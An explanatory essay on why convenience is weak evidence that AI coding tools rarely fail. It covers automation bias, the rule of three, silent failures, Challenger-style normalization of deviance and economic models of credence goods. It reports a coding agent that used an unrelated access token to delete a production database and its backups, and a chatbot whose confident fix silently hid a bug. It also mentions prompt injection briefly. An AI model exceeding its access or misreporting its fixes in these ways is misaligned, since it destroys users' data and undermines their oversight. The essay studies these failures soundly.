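# Whether the Ease of Using AI Tools Shows That Their Failures Are Rare

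## What it means to infer reliability from convenience

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Companies have built tools on them that write prose, answer questions and program computers. One such tool, a coding agent, takes a request in ordinary language, edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished code. People who find these tools quick and pleasant to use often conclude that they seldom go wrong. That may well be true of a given tool on a given task, but whether ease of use is a good reason to believe it is a separate question. Researchers were studying a closely related question in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits some forty years before coding agents existed.

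A hypothetical but ordinary case shows the difficulty of inferring reliability from convenience. A developer at a small retailer asks a coding agent for a function that merges duplicate customer accounts. In about a minute, the agent produces the function and a set of tests, which pass. The tests confirm that the function merges accounts with the same email address and keeps accounts with different addresses separate. The developer skims the code and ships it, and it causes no apparent problems for several weeks. Then the company imports a batch of customers who signed up in its shops and never gave an email address. The function treats the blank email fields as matching and merges several hundred customers into one account, overwriting their records. No test covered blank addresses and the program didn't crash, so the staff learn of the loss only when customers start to call.

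In a similar case, David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, told Fortune (2026) that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but relied on false assumptions about the company's own system and would have crashed its database. This is a vendor's anecdote about a near miss, so it shows only that AI assistants sometimes write such code.

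### Three things that "it works" runs together

Convenience is how little effort it takes to start using a tool, get an output and accept it. Reliability is the probability that the tool gives a correct result on the tasks its users give it. NIST, the US standards agency, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, which defines it in terms of performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions". The merging function shows why the conditions matter. It was right for every customer with an email address, but those results gave no information about customers without one.

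Users can make an AI tool more convenient by checking its output less before accepting it. A developer who skims the output will find the tool more convenient than a colleague who reads every line, even though the tool is equally reliable for both. Some of the convenience that people take as a sign of quality therefore comes from how little they check.

When the developer says in the third week that the function works, the remark covers three quantities. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the tool goes wrong, whether or not anyone notices. Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens. Visibility is whether there is any sign of the failure when the user accepts the output. A failure with no such sign is called a silent failure. The merging function had a single failure mode (a way of going wrong), which was severe and silent. It was also an escaped error, meaning that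 it passed every check and reached use.

Safety engineers have long assessed the probability of a failure separately from how easy it is to detect. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a risky process, a team lists the ways each step can fail and scores each one for severity, probability and detectability, usually out of ten. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper on the method in health care, describes how the team then multiplies the three scores into one risk number. Failures that are harder to detect conventionally score higher, so two faults with equal severity and probability can differ tenfold in risk number if only one of them sets off an alarm.

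*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same engineering tradition. It uses "reliability" to mean more than the probability of success, including consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, because an average success rate hides much of what a user needs to know. Its measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs of one task that succeed. An agent that succeeds on half its runs of every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both succeed 50% of the time, but only the second fails on particular tasks that a user can learn to avoid.

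Their safety score separates how often an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, from how bad the breach is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

Severity runs from 0.25 for low harm to 1 for high harm. An agent that commits low-harm violations in 8% of tasks and one that commits high-harm violations in 2% both score 0.98, though few owners of a customer database would consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately. They leave safety out of their overall average because good behaviour on most tasks could hide a rare catastrophe.

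How visible a failure is varies independently of both. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that handles bookings for car rental firms, ran into a credential problem during a routine task. As Boran (2026) recounts, it used an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, wiping out the production database and all its backups in nine seconds. That failure was about as severe as the retailer's, but it was easy to notice. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is the classic case of a failure that was hard to notice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, report that its automated navigation malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, without the crew intervening, before it ran aground.

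A tool can also hide a fault while seeming to fix it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the software security firm Trail of Bits, describes a user whose copy of Vendetect, a plagiarism detector for code, crashed. The user turned to the AI model Claude, which attributed the crash to a recursive function and rewrote it, with a long and confident explanation. The crash disappeared, but the program's output was now empty. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's operating system could not tell apart. The project's existing tests failed and the reviewer caught the mistake, but a reviewer who had checked only that the crash was gone would have approved the change.

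### The inference and its three strengths

Written out in steps, the reasoning from convenience to reliability runs as follows.

1. The tool is easy to use.
2. A tool that often failed would be troublesome to use.
3. So the tool's failures are rare.

If frequent failure would bring trouble, and there is no trouble, then failure is not frequent. That inference is valid, but step 2 is weak because it holds only for failures that harm the user and that the user notices soon enough to connect with the tool. The failures of the retailer's function met none of these conditions in its first weeks. The argument also changes its subject between steps 1 and 2, since "easy" describes the moment of use and "troublesome" covers everything that follows from it. Even when the conclusion is true, it tells us only how often the tool fails, not how severe the failures are. The everyday version of the argument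 skips most of these steps. The University of Kent's blog post for students, *AI is so good now, do I really still need to fact-check?*, describes how an answer that comes quickly and reads smoothly feels trustworthy, and how people then pass it on unchecked.

People can draw the inference at different strengths, and much confusion comes from defending a modest version and acting on a bold one.

Few if any writers argue outright that convenience proves reliability. A program that returned confident nonsense within a second would be extremely convenient but unreliable. Practitioners do not profess the claim either. When Sonar, a vendor of code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers in 2026, 96% had doubts about the reliability of AI-generated code, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. The nearest thing to a defence is an argument that Trail of Bits heard at an industry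 meeting, that developers will soon never need to look at code, just as they stopped reading the machine-level instructions that compilers produce. That argument rests on the analogy with compilers, not on ease of use. The firm replies that a compiler preserves the meaning of a program and always gives the same result, whereas a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Preserving meaning is the more important difference, because a tool could vary its wording and still be right every time, while a perfectly consistent tool could keep repeating the same mistake.

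**Convenience is some evidence of reliability.** An observation supports a hypothesis when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A tool that failed often and visibly would be inconvenient, because its users would have to retry, repair and complain, so ease of use is evidence against frequent, visible failure. Market selection may also favor reliable tools, as buyers abandon those that keep failing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues from experience in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*. He writes that a coding agent asked for a simple web endpoint that runs a database query is "just going to do it right", and that it has done so repeatedly. His confidence deserves some weight because he has 25 years of practice and is describing a narrow, familiar kind of task. But it rests on outputs he was able to judge, which is better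 evidence than how easy they were to get. Willison also observes that the old outward signs of care are less reliable than they were. A project with a hundred commits, a good readme and thorough tests once implied weeks of attention, and he can now produce one in half an hour.

**Convenience entitles the user to stop checking.** This version of the inference adds a decision to the belief that failures are rare. Even if the belief is correct, the decision should also depend on how bad a failure would be and how much effort a check would take. A user who stops checking also stops gathering evidence, and will go on finding nothing wrong whatever the failure rate. Yet people often act on this version, sometimes against their own stated views. Willison admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for production systems, and feels guilty about it. He sees in this an element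 of the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from their own rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. Checking can also lapse without anyone deciding to stop. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from the analytics vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which show that the number of code changes merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI use. He attributes the rise to reviewers who could not keep up with the volume.

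Some developers openly defend not reading AI-written code, but they appeal to other safeguards rather than to convenience. In *Software 2.0*, the developer Aaron Stannard says he rarely reviews the code of a parser that helps another of his programs decide which commands it may run without asking. His reasons are that the parser has a narrow job, that a test suite runs thousands of real commands through it in under a minute, and that daily use gives him quick feedback. He adds that most software lacks these advantages and that people should read most AI-written code. In a later post, from August, Willison (2026) likewise argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. *The Z/L Continuum*, a conference talk by Volkov (2026), asks which changes need human inspection and which need stronger systems of proof. All three replace one kind of checking with another,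 so none supports the retailer's developer, who treated a minute's work and a few passing tests as sufficient.

### Overreliance, automation bias and complacency

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examines how automating most of a job affects the people who still do the rest. It deals mainly with the process industries, where automatic controllers ran a plant while a human operator watched. The operator still had to monitor the controls and take over when they failed, and automation made both tasks harder. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot attend to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without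 noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the unusual conditions that make it necessary also demand more skill than normal. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

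*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument from earlier studies and contains no experiment of its own. Its link between a good record and weaker monitoring also applies to AI tools, and later experiments on trust and vigilance have tested that link. Its half-hour limit on watching a dial has no direct counterpart, because a programmer can read code at leisure. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. They added an irony closely related to convenience, in which cheap cloud computing let developers bypass company procedures and the resulting systems could be less dependable.

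In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the terms that most later work uses. They call the voluntary switching on or off of automation its use. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. When a fault is very rare, most alerts from even a fairly accurate alarm will be false unless its designers allow for that. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people around it. Disuse matters here because it involves the reverse of the inference from convenience. Users may decide that a tool is unreliable because its interruptions and warnings annoy them, even when it is working properly.

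Overreliance, the core of misuse, means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, or delegating a task that the user should have kept. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, not an attitude. People can rely on a tool to save time or effort even if they do not trust it, which would explain why developers who doubt AI-generated code still ship it unread. By this definition, someone who sensibly accepts a thousand outputs, one of them wrong, has overrelied once, so an instance of overreliance does not by itself show that the user's policy was foolish.

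Automation bias and complacency both encourage people to infer reliability from convenience. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has so far worked well. The retailer's developer was complacent if they skimmed the fifty-first function because the first fifty had turned out fine. The developer would have shown automation bias by siding with the agent's code after a colleague mentioned the customers without email addresses. Lee and See propose calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches what the system can do and attaches to particular functions of it. Trust in "the agent" as a whole is too coarse for a tool that handles one kind of customer record correctly and destroys another.

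### What each kind of study can establish

A randomised trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, so a difference in outcome can be attributed to the condition. It can show that a tool made work faster or worse for the participants, tasks and period it covered, but an afternoon's trial will miss a fault that surfaces after six weeks. An observational study compares people or projects as they are. It can follow thousands of teams over months of real work, as Faros AI did, but teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from the rest in other ways, or change in other ways at the same time, and the comparison alone cannot separate those causes. Surveys show what people believe and remember noticing. The 96% in Sonar's survey measures doubt among developers, and no survey of users can count failures they never saw. An incident report can establish that a failure mode is real and sometimes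 how it unfolded. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records that a company strongly encouraged AI coding tools and that a developer lost his job after deploying generated code that brought down a production system. To compute a failure rate, one would also need to know how many similar deployments went well. Adding up many entries does not solve this problem, because people may report some types of failure more readily than others, as Bainbridge noted of operating errors in 1983.

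## What a record of trouble-free use can show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to calculate how strongly convenience supports reliability. Suppose that half of all AI tools are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable tools and 80% of the unreliable ones are convenient. These figures are made up, but the 80% is plausible because almost any tool built on a language model accepts plain requests and answers quickly. Out of 100 reliable tools and 100 unreliable ones, 90 of the reliable tools and 80 of the unreliable ones would be convenient. Finding a tool convenient should therefore raise the estimated probability that it is reliable from 50% to 90/170, or about 53%.

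The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two percentages, here 1.125. If failures were so troublesome that only 20% of unreliable tools felt convenient, the same calculation would give 82%. The ratio can also fall below one, because a vendor can make an unreliable tool more pleasant by removing warnings and requests for confirmation. If 90% of unreliable tools were convenient for that reason, against 80% of reliable ones, convenience would lower the probability to 47%. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.125 would raise the probability to 76%, but asking ten colleagues who like the same interface adds little, because they are mostly repeating the same observation.

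### The rule of three

A long run of uses without a failure is much better evidence that failures are rare than ease of use is. If every use has the same probability p of failure, failures are independent of one another, and the user notices all of them, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The chance of 200 such uses is less than 1 in 28,000 for a tool that fails in 5% of uses, 82% for one that fails in 0.1%, and 98% for one that fails in 0.01%. So 200 uses without a failure all but rule out a failure rate of 5%, but do little to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. A user who initially considered those two rates equally likely should end up only 54% confident of having the better tool.

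To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is the "rule of three", which gives an upper bound of 1.5% for 200 uses. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when they reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

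The bound is a worst case, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. Careless use of the bound can also exaggerate a risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. If a ten-step job has run 200 times without trouble, adding up a bound of 1.5% for each step gives 15%, although the 200 clean jobs directly support a bound of 1.5% for the whole job. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the information available beforehand. For an AI tool, that would include test results on similar tasks, which may well be more informative than one person's 200 uses.

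### Failures that nobody notices

In practice, a user's record contains only the failures that the user noticed. If that is a share d of all failures, a clean record puts a bound on d × p, and the bound on the true failure rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

A user who notices one failure in five can conclude from 200 trouble-free uses only that the failure rate is below about 7.5%. Lowering that bound to 1.5% would take 1,000 such uses. The user cannot learn d, the share of failures they notice, from the record, because 200 good outputs look the same to them as 190 good outputs and ten unnoticed failures. It has to be measured another way, for instance through experiments that count how many known errors people miss.

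A single value of d also hides differences between failure modes. The retailer's developer would have noticed almost every crash but almost no wrongful merges, so several weeks without apparent trouble were good evidence only that crashes were rare.

### Low rates and large numbers

Even a low failure rate can produce many failures. Suppose 50 people at a firm each accept 200 outputs a day from a tool that fails 0.5% of the time, a third of the upper bound that 200 clean uses can support. Of the 10,000 outputs the firm accepts each day, 50 on average will be wrong. On a typical day, about 18 of the 50 people will encounter no failures. If people notice only one failure in five, about 41 will believe they had a clean day. Most of the staff can then honestly report that the tool gave them no trouble, while about 40 unnoticed failures a day enter the firm's work.

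Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived a formula for looking ahead from a clean record. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for any period without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again. The same holds if we count uses instead of hours, so a tool that has worked 200 times without a failure has an even chance of working another 200. Its chance of getting through a firm's next 10,000 outputs without a failure is 200/10,200, or about 2%. Someone with good independent reasons to expect reliability could put both figures higher, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not from the 200 uses.

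### Failures too rare for experience to rule out

By the same arithmetic, much more failure-free use is needed when a single failure would be a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even that rate, they note, leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testing ten copies around the clock would take about 114,000 years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000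 copies would take 114 years.

Few AI tools need to be as safe as an airliner, but the problem also arises at lower standards of safety. Suppose a coding agent destroys something irreplaceable once in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, a user would need 300,000 clean tasks to show that the rate is no higher than that. At 200 tasks a day and 250 working days a year, this would take one developer six years. About six in ten developers with that workload would get through a given year without an incident, and they would base their confidence in the agent on 50,000 successful tasks.

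Faster testing gets around part of this. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can confirm very low failure rates for some slow systems by running the tests much faster than real time. They add that someone must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the tests were trustworthy, including whether they would detect a failure. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their earlier paper, because what one can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

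Another idea is to have a second tool check the first. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input only once in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone who tries to handle them. Two AI models trained on much the same text may well share weak spots too, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right than the multiplication suggests.

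### When the tasks or the model change

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and that one user's experience may differ considerably from another's. This problem is acute with AI tools because they are jagged, meaning that their reliability differs greatly between tasks that look alike to the user. Suppose that 190 of a developer's 200 clean uses were routine web pages and the other ten moved customer data between databases. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5% for the whole record but 26% for the ten data moves alone. The 26% figure is the relevant one if the next month's work consists of moving data.

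Succeeding at one task many times differs from succeeding at many tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published evaluations in which AI developers reported zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. The report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as a success if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can simply be used as n in a formula for independent trials, and a 0% reported without the number of trials supports no bound on the true rate. The audit covered one selected document per developer, so it does not show how common these practices are.

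A change of model weakens the record in a different way, because the user may see the same interface while relying on a new model. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a milder case, the repair of a program. A bad repair can make the program less reliable by any amount, and the only way they see to regain high confidence is another long run without failures. A vendor's earlier successes are still some evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, they put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful models in a row, the formula gives a one in seven chance that the sixth will not succeed. They consider even this optimistic, because successive products are rarely as similar as the formula assumes.

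Formal audits face the same difficulty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical bounds on what AI agents with dangerous capabilities can do, warns that its certificates depend on modelling assumptions and "transport" assumptions (roughly, that results from the test setting carry over to actual use), which the audits do not test.

### Lapses that come to look safe

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can misread its own record in this way. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed, and engineers had seen O-rings eroding on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find managers who broke the rules,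 but found people who consistently followed their own decision procedure. Each time NASA accepted some erosion and the shuttle came back, that amount came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects*, which also covers the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, describes how the warning signs came to seem less serious. After a flight with damage, one with little or none would convince engineers that they had solved the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, while others happened so often that people took them as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

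*Challenger* was lost after 24 successful shuttle launches. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official accident report, Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The flight record did little to show which estimate was right. Twenty-four safe launches had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and were nearly certain if the managers were. An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure.

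There was better evidence than the count of lost shuttles. Feynman cites a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. He also argues that the O-rings were never supposed to erode, so each case of erosion was a warning even when the shuttle returned safely. Counting only lost shuttles left out these warnings. A developer makes the same mistake by forgetting the time a permission setting stopped an agent from deleting the wrong folder. Conditions had also changed. The engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F on the morning of the launch.

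Skipping code reviews can come to look safe in the same way. If the tool fails 1% of the time, a review would catch half of those failures, and a fifth of the ones it would catch surface quickly when nobody reviews the code, then one skipped review in 1,000 soon leads to a visible problem that the review would have prevented. A developer could skip 200 reviews and have an 82% chance of seeing no such problem. Skipping reviews also lowers d, which raises the upper bound that a clean record can place on the failure rate.

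*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger, who sees this pattern in companies that let AI systems act with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger is particularly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the tool will read. Another reason the rule of three fails here is that attackers choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure, so a year without failures may mean only that nobody has tried an attack.

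In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) extend Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI models. A clean record makes high failure rates less likely, even if it cannot prove that a system is safe, so they go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Their recommendation that companies treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" is easier to defend. The three cases they examine, *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all ended badly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often this kind of drift leads to failure. Some of the rules that people relax are probably unnecessary, but nobody investigates when no accident follows.

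### Where a smooth record is good evidence

Experience is still useful evidence when failures are obvious at once and the tasks stay the same. In that case d is close to 1, p is roughly constant, and the rule of three applies almost unchanged. Someone who has asked a tool for 3,000 short scripts of one kind, and seen every one run, can be fairly sure that fewer than one in 1,000 such scripts will fail to run. This doesn't show that the scripts compute the right thing, unless that too is obvious at a glance. Automated tests can extend this kind of evidence. Stannard, for example, can rerun his parser's whole test suite after every change. The tests lose some of their value if an agent has adjusted the code until the commands in the suite pass, because those commands are then no longer a fair sample of future ones.

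Littlewood and Strigini wrote that failure data could already be used in many cases to make accurate predictions for software that does not need extreme reliability, provided that the test cases were representative of real use. They also accepted that some very reliable products exist, such as the Bell telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. The evidence for such products comes from very many copies in operation. The pooled experience of an AI tool's users could likewise support far stronger conclusions than any one person's record, as long as they use the same version for similar work and report what goes wrong.

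When experience cannot rule out a disaster, safeguards can sometimes make it unnecessary to do so. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its record. They connect this limit with the practice of adding separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a company that keeps its backups where its coding agent cannot delete them has less need to know whether the agent wipes a database once in 10,000 tasks or once in a million.

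## What economic models say about adopting and checking a fallible tool

The best argument for inferring reliability from convenience is based on market competition. Customers can cancel an AI subscription in a minute and switch to any of many competing tools, so a tool that often fails should lose its users to one that doesn't. A convenient tool that has become widely used despite this competition is therefore likely to be reliable, and new users can benefit from other people's experience without a long record of their own.

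The argument's weakness is that customers leave only over failures they notice. Suppose one tool fails in 0.5% of uses and its users notice every failure, while another fails in 5% of uses and its users notice one failure in ten. Both produce one noticed failure in 200 uses, so by this reasoning they would lose customers at the same rate, although the second fails ten times as often. A vendor can keep customers just as well by halving the share of failures they notice as by halving the failure rate. Convenience is obvious to every user from the first day, so competition rewards it far more dependably than reliability.

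### What buyers can find out

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished "search qualities", which a buyer can judge by inspecting a product before purchase, from "experience qualities", which become apparent only afterwards. Buyers can mostly judge clothes by inspecting them, but they usually have to drink a wine to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, where the buyer may never learn whether they got what they needed. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still can't tell whether it needed all the new parts.

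AI outputs fall into all of these categories. The tone of a draft email is a search quality, because the user can judge it before sending. Whether a script runs is an experience quality. Whether the script is secure, whether a summary left out an important clause of a contract, and whether medical advice was right for the patient are usually credence qualities. The category also depends on the user. Someone who knows no Spanish has to trust a translation that a Spanish speaker could inspect. Checking can move an output from one category to another, as when a reader looks up a cited source instead of assuming it exists.

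Market discipline works much better for experience goods than for credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which sellers of experience goods provided better quality when they could build a reputation, and better still when they had to compete. The paper includes software among its examples of credence goods. In its own experiment, 936 students traded in a credence goods market over 16 rounds. Buyers needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. When nothing obliged sellers to provide sufficient quality, they gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive one. Competition lowered prices but did not make the market more efficient, and reputation had little effect. Liability, which meant that sellers had to provide sufficient quality, raised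 efficiency from below 20% of the possible gains to above 80%.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because sellers in the experiment knew when they were shortchanging a buyer, whereas an AI company seldom knows which of its tool's answers are wrong. The buyers also had an advantage over many AI users, since they saw their earnings after each round and could work out when a treatment had been insufficient. Deliberate cheating by AI providers is more plausible in billing. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid access to language models as a credence good and finds that providers have significant incentives to exploit what customers cannot verify, in a market with a growing number of small firms that have little reputation to lose.

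A tool's market success is therefore good evidence about its performance on the kind of task that made it successful. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the first widely adopted AI systems clustered in areas where people can verify an output in seconds, such as chat, images and short bursts of code. Customers in those areas could stop using a tool that failed. Success there is much weaker evidence about a coding agent of the same brand that spends a week restructuring a payments system, because few customers can judge that work.

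### Adopting a tool without knowing where it fails

A buyer who cannot judge an AI tool's individual outputs might rely on its average performance instead. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out when relying on the average is sensible for a tool that is excellent at one task and confidently wrong at a similar one.

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct numerical answer, which wanders at random as one moves along the line (formally, it follows a Brownian motion). Close neighbours therefore tend to have similar answers, but the answers drift apart with distance. The AI knows the correct answer at certain points, scattered at random with average density λ. Everywhere else, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the nearest known points on either side. For a task at x between known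 points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 2, it is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8, it is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. The average error across a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Using the tool on task x is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the tool's error on that task and q is the user's tolerance for error. Not using it is worth 0. Tolerance is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to check, and low when they do a lot of harm. A "blind" user, who cannot tell which tasks the tool does badly, has to use it for every task or for none, and should adopt it only if its average error is no greater than q.

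It is easy to underestimate that average. Gans asks the reader to imagine a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which sags. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span the walker experiences is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross, although the engineer's figure suggests that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Long gaps take up more of the line, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in one. With randomly scattered points, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ. Dividing by six gives an average error of 1/(3λ), so the blind user should adopt the tool only if

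q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who averaged over gaps instead of tasks would calculate half the true error.

This result assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real users may well cluster where the tool is strong, because common requests are also common in the AI's training text. A walker who spends 90% of the time on short spans experiences an average of only 2.6 metres, so the engineer's figure of 5 metres is too pessimistic for that person. Gans acknowledges that the same tool can look better or worse depending on how an evaluator samples tasks. An average score can therefore mislead a user in either direction, depending on the user's work.

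### Why a better model can stay jagged

In the model, scaling (building AI with more data and computing power) means adding known points, which makes failures smaller but does not spread them more evenly. If engineers double the density of pylons throughout the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, the walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, and a walker with a 6-metre limit can now cross. But the long spans are still four times the length of the short ones and still take up 80% of the walk. With randomly scattered points, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average length at any density, so the experienced gap is always twice the average one.

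Gans shows that developers who want to reduce the error users experience should split the longest gap. Suppose engineers can add one pylon to a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The walker's average, which weights each span by its length, is 6.8 metres. Splitting the long span reduces it to 3.6, while splitting the short one reduces it only to 6.6. The engineer's average, which counts each span equally, falls from 5 metres to 3.3 in both cases. Both changes would therefore improve the score equally on a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight, and customers who choose by such benchmarks would give developers no reason to prefer splitting the long gap.

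Popularity can also mislead because customers have different stakes. Gans compares a tool with a lower average error to one with fewer extreme errors. If large errors do disproportionate harm, users with little at stake should prefer the first tool and users with a lot at stake the second. A popular tool may therefore be an excellent choice for most of its customers but a poor one for a hospital.

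### What a user gains by seeing the gaps

A walker with a 6-metre limit has a tolerance q of 1, since the average error in a 6-metre gap is 6/6. If the walker crosses the original bridge without seeing the pylons, the tool is worth −0.13 per task on average. If the walker can see the pylons and uses the tool only on the short spans, the same tool is worth +0.13. A walker who knew the exact error at each point could also use it for the first 1.2 metres at either end of each long span, which would raise the average to about 0.24.

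Gans calls this ability calibration. A vendor can support it by reporting the tool's confidence honestly, or by making the tool decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise users have to learn by trial where the tool works. Gans's model suggests that this is fairly quick for a narrow routine with fixed templates and slow for open-ended work. Users may also carry over the wrong lessons from one task to another. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines whether people judge AI by the features of a task that matter to humans. If they do, someone who sees a tool solve a hard problem may wrongly expect it to solve every easier one.

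Gans's basic model mostly predicts too little use. Blind users reject a tool that would be valuable on some of their tasks. Cautious users who avoid an area after seeing errors there never find out that a later version has fixed it, which Gans calls an abstention trap. This trap is the opposite of overreliance, and it arises because users in the model learn from the errors they see. Their feedback on each task they try is noisy but unbiased. Silent failures would bias it, and users would then consider too large an area safe.

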